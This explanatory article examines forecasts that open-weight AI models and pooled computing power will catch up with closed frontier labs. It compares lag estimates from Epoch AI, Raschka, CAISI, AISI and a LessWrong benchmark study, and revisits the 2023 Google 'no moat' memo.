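# Will open-source AI match the frontier? Forecasts of open models and pooled computing power overtaking the closed labs

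## What the forecasts claim

Since 2023, researchers, company founders and users of forecasting sites have predicted that openly released AI models will catch up with the best models that companies keep to themselves. Others have predicted that computing power outside the leading companies, perhaps spread over thousands of owners and joined through the internet, could rival what those companies use. These are separate predictions, though people often use evidence about one to argue for the other. A developer with a small fraction of the best-equipped lab's hardware can produce a model that scores close to the best in the world.

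### Weights, training and FLOP

The chatbots and coding assistants in these forecasts run on large language models. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a 2026 newsletter article, says that a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of these numbers and takes up to several hundred gigabytes of storage. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

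Training produces the weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the usual procedure. The chips in one data centre analyse a batch of text, change the weights slightly so that the model fits that batch better, share the change with one another and go on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, went through this cycle about 235,000 times, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models.

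The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, each weight takes part in about six operations for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text (two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the correction). The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, which therefore took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs are more than a thousand times bigger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. FLOP per second measures hardware speed. Machines that sustain 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need a little over three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

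More compute has reliably produced better models, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls the one lesson of the last decade in AI. Forecasters therefore use compute to predict capability. Compute is an imperfect predictor because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation.

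### Open-weight, open-source and the frontier

A closed lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, keeps the weights of its best models on servers it controls and sells access to them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem.

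In the strict sense, "open source" requires more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it fully. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, comes with its data and training code, but better-known releases such as Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss do not.

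Most people who forecast the success of "open-source AI" use the term loosely to mean open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records a continuing disagreement over which components a developer must publish and whether a licence that restricts use can still be open source.

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. An open-weight model could in principle set it. The distance between open-weight models and the frontier can be measured in time or in points. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. The score gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. If the frontier gains one point a month, a four-month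 lag is worth four points, but if it gains two points a month, the same lag is worth eight.

### Four claims

Four predictions hide under the slogan that open AI will match the frontier:

1. Open-weight models will stay a few months behind (the steady-lag claim).
2. An open-weight model will equal or lead the frontier (the parity claim).
3. Developers of open models will have as much computing power as the closed labs (the equal-compute claim).
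4. Computing power pooled from many owners will exceed that of the labs (the pooled-compute claim).

People who accept a steady lag still disagree about its length. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months since January 2026. *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, is based on a lag of at least a year, but a commenter there objects that the actual lag has not exceeded eight months since mid-2023.

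Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the boldest claim of parity in October 2023: "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* quotes the remark. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* makes the more modest claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. Taken literally, this means open models would never reach parity, because a lag that keeps halving never reaches zero.

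The equal-compute claim currently has the least support. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. The claim also depends on which companies count as open. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For years it was the company people most associated with open weights, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first closed model, which moved its computing power to the closed side of the comparison.

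Open compute is the computing power outside the closed labs that could train openly released models, whether one company owns it or many people contribute it. Pooled compute is the part that many separate owners contribute over the internet. Pluralis and Gensyn, two firms that argue for pooled compute, build networks for it and so have a commercial interest in the answer. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle stands in the way. Gensyn's *GPT Home* draws on SETI@home and Folding@home, projects in which volunteers lent their computers to science.

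The forecast that pooled computing power will overtake the closed labs has not yet come true. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But nobody has combined the rest into one pool, and much of it is used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, serve existing models or do other work for paying customers. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

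The four claims depend on each other less than the slogan suggests. Steady lag and parity can't both be true on the same date, but open models could lag for years and then catch up. Parity could also happen without either of the compute claims being true, because a company with a tenth of a lab's hardware might use it better, distil a closed model, or copy a method once it becomes known.

Equal total compute also would not bring parity by itself, because it may be split among separate training runs. Ten firms that each have a tenth of a lab's hardware match the lab in total, but if they work separately, each can train a model with only a tenth as many operations.

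If a pool had more compute than the closed labs, open models could be trained with more compute than closed ones, provided that the pool's organisers released what they trained. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that pooled compute could still produce closed weights, leaving contributors without control of the models they helped train. Even a pool that released everything could fall short of the frontier, because contributors may split their machines among rival projects and slow connections waste some of the work. A naive extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times the FLOP of centralised training to reach the same result.

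An open-weight model that outscores one leading closed model, but not the best one, is not at the frontier. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* is a bet on a fixed target, which open models can beat while still trailing the frontier by a steady lag.

If a company trains a model in its private data centre and then releases the weights, the model is fully open-weight and counts towards parity. The company's machines also count as open compute, but the release is not evidence for pooling. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes such a release as sharing an artifact without sharing the capacity to produce it.

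A model still counts as open-weight even if very few people can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so it needs 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it in memory. That is feasible for a university or a mid-sized company, but not for a person with a laptop.

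### What a forecast must specify

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that confident opinions about AI tend to be too vague to refute. No evidence could disprove "AIs can never reason", for example, whereas "an AI system will never beat a human at Go" was specific enough to be proved wrong. His own question about open models, which a user copied into Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, is also specific enough to test. The delay runs from when a closed model becomes available to a broad audience until an equal open one becomes available for download. Any model that people can download counts as open, and an open model counts as equal if its average score is at least as high across a diverse range of benchmarks (standard tests).

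Even with rules this clear, people get different answers. Carlini writes that the delay between GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 405B was two years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released its model in July 2024, so the delay under his own rule is sixteen months. The Manifold commenter who disputes the one-year lag compares the same Llama model with GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and gets eight months. The lag depends on which closed model the open one is considered to have matched.

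The choice of benchmark can decide the forecast. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the downward trend in open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score by the firm Artificial Analysis, until it reached zero on the date in his title. He then repeated the exercise on 18 of the firm's measures and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months, which supports the claim of a steady lag rather than parity. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

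The LeCun market was to resolve Yes if the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky judged open models decisively "more powerful or more cost-efficient" than closed ones at the end of 2025. The detailed criteria were stricter, requiring open models either to fill the leaderboards, with closed ones far behind, or to take most of what businesses spend on running AI. A commenter on a later copy of Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* objected that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, already matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. The objection is strong if "cost-efficient" is read alone, but very weak under the detailed criteria.

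The date when open models reach the frontier depends on how "frontier" is defined. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks the same question for a series of years. It resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and the site annulled the 2026 question. Yet in February 2025 Epoch AI reported that downloadable models lagged behind the top performers. "Frontier" in the Metaculus question presumably meant membership of a leading group, not the single best model.

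The definition of "open" matters just as much. The creator of the LeCun market accepted models with proprietary but widely available licences, such as Llama's, and Carlini's rule does too. The Open Source Initiative's definition would exclude most of the leading contenders, making parity much harder to reach.

One participant in the Manifold discussion of the one-year lag points out that closed labs use new models internally for months before releasing them. Another replies that outsiders do not know the equivalent interval for Chinese labs either. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the measured lag, but it would also make the question nearly impossible to settle from public scores. Carlini's release-date rule is workable, though it understates how far ahead the closed labs are in private.

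Forecasters who compare computing power have to say whether they count hardware under its owner or its user, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI counts by use, so it would move that capacity from xAI's total to Anthropic's. Forecasters must also choose whether to count all the hardware a group controls or only the hardware used for its largest single training run.

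### Why people care

Price is the most obvious reason to choose an open model. When the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, Epoch AI described it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Independence is a close second. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep running it, while a customer of a closed lab must accept its price changes and its decisions to retire old models. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* gives the example of two Claude models that Anthropic withdrew from sale, which forced every application built on them to switch models or stop working.

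Criminals can also use open models, and they can strip out the safeguards by further training. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes substantial hardware and skill. That is plausible, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework and has an interest in the conclusion.

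How much a lag protects anyone is in dispute. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years, barely mentions open models. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* objects that with a one-year lag, any capability that frightens the leading lab in 2028 will be available to the general public in 2029. Kokotajlo replied, without much confidence, that by then far stronger closed systems could detect and stop people who misused the older capability. Both sides accept a lag of about a year for the sake of argument.

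*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls large data centres an attractive lever for oversight, because they are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. If open models matched the frontier, governments could still use that lever as long as the companies behind the best open-weight models trained them in large data centres. Regulators would have to act before release, because afterwards there would be no one to regulate. Governments would lose the lever if developers trained frontier-scale models on pooled computing power, because there would be no single site for an inspector to find.

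## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests. Some comes from how researchers calculate the lag, because they count from different starting points and disagree about when an open model has matched a closed one.

### Lag and score gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, the day Dborin's extrapolation had the lag reaching zero. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from version to version, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

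The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which is 31 points lower. To measure the lag, Raschka looked for the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least 337. That was 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, so the lag was 93 days.

The 31-point gap is meaningful only within this index and can't be compared with the 8-point gap that Epoch AI reports on a different scale. Most people quote the lag, presumably because days are easier to compare across tests. But if neither side releases anything for a month, the lag grows by a month even though the score gap doesn't change.

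When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, for example, the lag was 64 days, the age of Fable 5.1. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka gives lags at release of 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Ergo, released on 1 December with a score of 323, was the best American open-weight model and trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

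The lag averaged over every day will be longer than the lag at release. If each new open leader arrives 64 days behind and holds its place for 60 days, the lag climbs from 64 to 124 days before the next release resets it, and the average is 94 days.

A single release can also change the measured lag considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on the Intelligence Index, puts DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap it records. DeepSeek-R1 followed less than four weeks later and was 130 days behind on Raschka's scale, or a little over four months. The two indexes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lag quoted in early January 2025 would have been more than twice the lag quoted at the end of the month.

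All these figures measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, so they can't show how long the current closed leader will stay ahead. On 3 December no open-weight model had reached Fable 5.2's score of 368, so the lag at that level was not yet known.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times since 2024 and has changed its method. In November 2024 it estimated that the best open model equalled closed ones "but with a lag of about one year", according to the lead researcher, Ben Cottier, quoted in TIME.

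In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at 3.5 months. Its 90% confidence interval was wide, running from 1.1 months to 5.3. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch AI measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model got there, then averaged these lags. The score gap between the best closed and best open-weight models at the same date averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

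The 3.5-month average includes at least one much longer lag. By Epoch AI's count, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 did so with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126, a difference that is not statistically significant.

At least part of the fall between the two headline estimates, from twelve months to three in a year, comes from a change of method. The October 2025 series starts in January 2023, so it includes GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the same models that illustrated the earlier estimate of a year.

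In May 2026 Epoch AI changed the method again. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months. The score gap averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better." Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the index from each sample. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. This test favors open models, because one that loses in 19 of 20 samples still counts as level. Noisier data would also make the lag look shorter, since more closed models would fall within the margin. When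 Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Under the lenient rule, it could tie with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model if enough of the reruns favored it.

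The score gap also fluctuated during those months. In early March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 9.5 points above Kimi K2.5. In late April GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6.

The most recent estimates of the gap are the least reliable, because testers take months to score new models. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked too large for this reason. The best open-weight model scored by then was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, about ten points below GPT-5. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, an open-weight model from July 2025, was only four points below GPT-5. The warning was right, though OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of two models Epoch AI had named as likely improvements on R1, scored slightly below R1.

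### Four lags for one Llama

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. According to TIME, Epoch AI reported that year that the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind, and both figures are correct.

The 16-month gap starts from the closed model, GPT-4, as it would under Carlini's rule. The 71-day gap starts from the open model and runs back to the first closed model with an equal score. Counting back 71 days from 23 July 2024 gives 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

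The figures differ so much because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 and nearly matched the newer GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1 and GPT-4o scored 128.4. DeepSeek-V2, another open model, had reached GPT-4's level on this index about two months before Llama did.

Epoch AI's own index gives a third estimate of the lag, which is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and Epoch AI treated Llama 3.1 405B as level with it, although Sonnet had the higher score, at 130. The Manifold commenter who compared Llama with GPT-4 Turbo got a fourth estimate, eight months.

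The right figure depends on what someone wants to know. A regulator asking how long only closed labs will have a dangerous ability needs the time from GPT-4 to the first open model that matched it. A customer choosing a model in July 2024 would have cared more about the 71 days or the tie with Sonnet.

### Tests that give a longer lag

*How far behind are open models* (2026) provides the best evidence that the short estimates understate the gap. The people who run WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, posted the study on the forum LessWrong. They collected results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep secret.

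For each benchmark, the team set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed each threshold to when the first open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, so each of those crossings gave a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 is the same interval. The results are based on about 110 crossings.

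The team measured lag the same way on public and private tests, so the method can't explain why the private lag is nearly twice as long. It does help explain why both lags are longer than Raschka's figure. When an open model passes several thresholds at once, the team counts a separate lag for each, and closed models may have passed the lowest one long before.

A commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. A team member replied that the model was closer to the frontier than that, but that the gap it had closed was about ten months old. The commenter then calculated that a hypothetical score of 40% would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

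The private figure is therefore the typical age of the gaps that open models had just closed. It probably overstates the distance between the best open model and the closed model it equals. The average excludes thresholds that no open model has yet crossed. The team dates each gap to the release of the open model that closed it, so that this exclusion doesn't bias the current estimate or its comparison with earlier years.

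Two other features of the study call for some caution. Few benchmarks had been run on every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each recorded "first" was plausible. The team overruled some of its judgements, always to include more data. Benchmarks also tend to be run on more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing. The lag is then measured from too early a date and comes out too long.

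The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure using a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI was comparing the best public American models with the best public Chinese ones, which in practice came close to comparing closed models with open ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and was only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it has recorded.

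A difference of almost six months may reflect only a small disagreement about how good the model is. Eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro's release was late August 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index (ECI), GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.6. If CAISI thinks the DeepSeek model is about as good as GPT-5 and Artificial Analysis thinks it is about as good as Sonnet 4.6, they are only two or three ECI points apart. When many closed models have similar scores, a slight change in an open model's score can change its lag by months.

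The testers' settings can cause changes of that size. The commenter on the LessWrong study pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79% in CAISI's run of ARC-AGI-2, while the test's makers reported about 69% and 85%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's run. Comparing that score with the makers' scores for closed models would have made DeepSeek look about six points worse than it should, so the LessWrong team left out CAISI's results.

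The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities in July 2026. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. The strongest open-weight model it had tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through over many steps, it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, an article on the news site The Decoder, also reports AISI's warning that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

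CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This fits with AISI's finding, because in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. An open model that matches the closed frontier of February can therefore be only four months behind and still be far less capable than the April frontier.

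By October the next version, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Its score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, in March or April. The two big jumps came around then, so it's unclear from this estimate whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with them.

### Why the measurements disagree

People who favour longer estimates of the gap usually suspect that developers of open models tune them to public tests. A developer may leave benchmark questions in its training data, or it may "hillclimb" by repeatedly adjusting a model in whatever way raises its benchmark scores. Either would raise scores on public tests more than on private ones, which is the pattern in the LessWrong study. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

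In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with six as his median guess. Raschka's figure is 95 days. Mowshowitz thought it likely that the model did better on benchmarks than in practice. He noted that all its benchmark results came from its highest effort setting, at which it typically wrote far more text than the leading closed models did in similar tests. He was writing in July, before many people had used the model, and said he was less certain than usual.

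However, the LessWrong team checked where all 17 sets of scores came from and found that several of the private tests weren't fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The questions in the ARC-AGI tests pass through closed labs' servers whenever someone tests those labs' models. Both leaks would help closed models, making open ones look further behind.

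The private tests also differ in content. All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning tests were private, and open models lagged longest in that category. They may do worse on those tests because they have never seen the questions or because they are worse at that kind of question, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Tuning probably explains part of the difference between a lag of four to six months and one of eight to ten, but nobody has shown how much.

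The team suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because closed labs have more business customers, and so more feedback from daily use, while every developer trains on tasks that are easy to mark automatically. This is plausible, though the team calls it speculation. Buyers may not care much about the lag. Another commenter on the study had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes preferred Qwen3.6 27B, a far smaller open-weight model, for programming. Qwen automated the boring parts and forced him to keep reading the code.

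The main defence of open models is that some testers don't run them properly. Testers with private questions don't want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, so the LessWrong team, Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, all use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes introduce bugs that make a model slightly worse. Closed models run on servers that their developers control or approve, so these bugs would lower almost only open models' scores, and mostly on private tests.

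Testers can compare several hosts, which the LessWrong team says often helps, but subtle faults are hard to spot. They could avoid the problem by running the weights on their own machines, which was easy when a good open model fitted on a few chips but is becoming impractical for the largest ones. No one has published an estimate of how many months faulty hosting adds to the gap on private tests, so for now the possibility of such faults is a reason to treat ten months as a high estimate. Faulty hosting can't explain why open models are still four to six months behind on public tests.

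Saturated tests make the lag look shorter. Once the best closed models answer nearly every question correctly, an open model can match their scores even if they are far stronger. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is close to this point. The LessWrong study used it mainly to cover the early years, and most of its scores come from the developers.

Researchers deal with saturation by bringing in harder tests. SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. It judges Meta's Llama 2 70B from mid-2023, which it calls the first open model to approach the frontier, on four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art that year. Indexes such as the ECI combine old and new tests into one scale, which works only if enough open models have scores on the new tests.

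The lag also depends on the skill being tested. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, another report from The Decoder, describes a ranking in which people compare web pages that models build. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came first with 1,679 points, ahead of the closed Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. If the ranking uses the ordinary Elo scale from chess, that 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's page over Claude Fable 5's only about 57% of the time.

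On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the same model solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. The gap on furniture assembly falls in between. Epoch AI asked models to reason about 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of construction. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose steadily, that lag equals about 36 percentage points.

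The lag is long in mathematics and short in web design, so people can cite whichever subject supports their view. The cyber results are just as narrow and shouldn't be treated as a measure of general ability. But CAISI's estimate of eight months and the LessWrong team's estimate of eight to ten both come from a range of tests, so critics can't attribute the longer figures to one unusual subject. Averages also hide differences between subjects, as Dborin's split between coding and his other measures showed.

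Given all these biases, open models probably trail by more than three to four months on work that doesn't resemble a public benchmark. Six to eight months is a more reasonable guess, though a very uncertain one.

### Models that no figure counts

Every measurement so far counts the lag from the day the closed model was released. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI points out that closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's May 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

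Developers of open models also hold finished models before publishing the weights, so the correction depends on the difference between the two delays. The real delays are private, but if, for example, a closed lab held a model for three months and an open developer held one for one month, the measured lag would be two months too short. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days would then become about four months.

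Kimi K3 had a further delay, visible to outsiders, between its launch and the release of its weights. When Mowshowitz wrote about it, Moonshot was already offering the model through its own paid service but had not yet released the weights. Raschka measures the lag up to the date the weights become public. Customers willing to rent the model could use it before then, but it was in effect still a closed model.

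The lag also doesn't measure who can use the weights. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 in a compressed format that needs about half a byte per parameter. Even so, the files come to about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), a Tom's Hardware article on a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The weights alone would fill 20 H100 chips, compared with 35 at a full byte per parameter. A working service needs extra memory for every conversation in progress, and the set-up Mozilla describes has 64 or more chips. The developers of vLLM, a program for running such models, say K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 chips, and several machines to serve many users.

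People with less hardware have to settle for weaker models. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index current at the start of September 2026, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score. The best that fitted on a single chip scored 40, or 23 points below the top. Mozilla's trend fit puts open models a little over four months behind closed ones, but Tom's Hardware notes that such figures compare models that both run in somebody else's data centre.

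The lag is longer for people who run models on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. Most users of the largest open-weight models will rent them from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed model, but they can choose between hosts and switch if the price rises.

The table gives the main measurements by date. Some of the lags are averages over months, and others describe one model on its release date.

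| Measure | Date | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's report, in TIME | November 2024 | About 1 year | Best open models against the top closed ones |
| Epoch AI, consumer hardware | August 2025 | 1 year or less | Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card |
| Epoch AI, ECI | October 2025 | 3.5 months (interval 1.1 to 5.3) | Average over score levels, January 2023 to October 2025 |
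| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, ECI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule | Daily average, January to May 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Nine benchmarks with published questions |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Eight benchmarks with wholly or partly hidden questions |
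| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Visual and spatial reasoning from photographs |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks |
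| Raschka, at release | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Raschka, on the day | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | The same model and index, 29 days later |

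## Forecasts that the gap would close or widen, and what happened

No forecast that open models would overtake the closed labs has come true so far. Other forecasters expected the closed labs to pull away, but open models' lag has held steady or shrunk.

### Forecasts that open models would catch up

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, told colleagues in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI was "positioned to win this arms race" and that open-source developers would beat both. The document leaked in May, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author.

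Sernau was writing a few weeks after somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. Hobbyists soon had it running on a phone and a MacBook, and university groups turned it into chatbots for $100 to $300 each. Sernau gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. One layer of a model might hold its weights in a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, and ordinary further training can change all 16 million. LoRA keeps that grid fixed and trains two smaller grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, then adds their product to the original, so it trains only 64,000 numbers, 250 times fewer.

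People can also stack these updates, with one person adding skill at dialogue and another adding tool use. Google, by contrast, lost its accumulated improvements whenever it trained a new giant model from scratch. Sernau expected the cheap improvements to accumulate until they outweighed the advantage of a bigger model. He thought the same had already happened with images, where the open model Stable Diffusion had made OpenAI's DALL-E increasingly irrelevant. He also thought secrecy would not help, because researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

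His evidence on quality was weak. He wrote that the best of the small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and cited a test of Koala, a $100 chatbot from Berkeley. People preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons, but that figure counts every tie as a success for Koala. SemiAnalysis later compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, a newer and much larger model than Koala, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT. On an average of four tests, scaled so that the best model of the period scores 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9.

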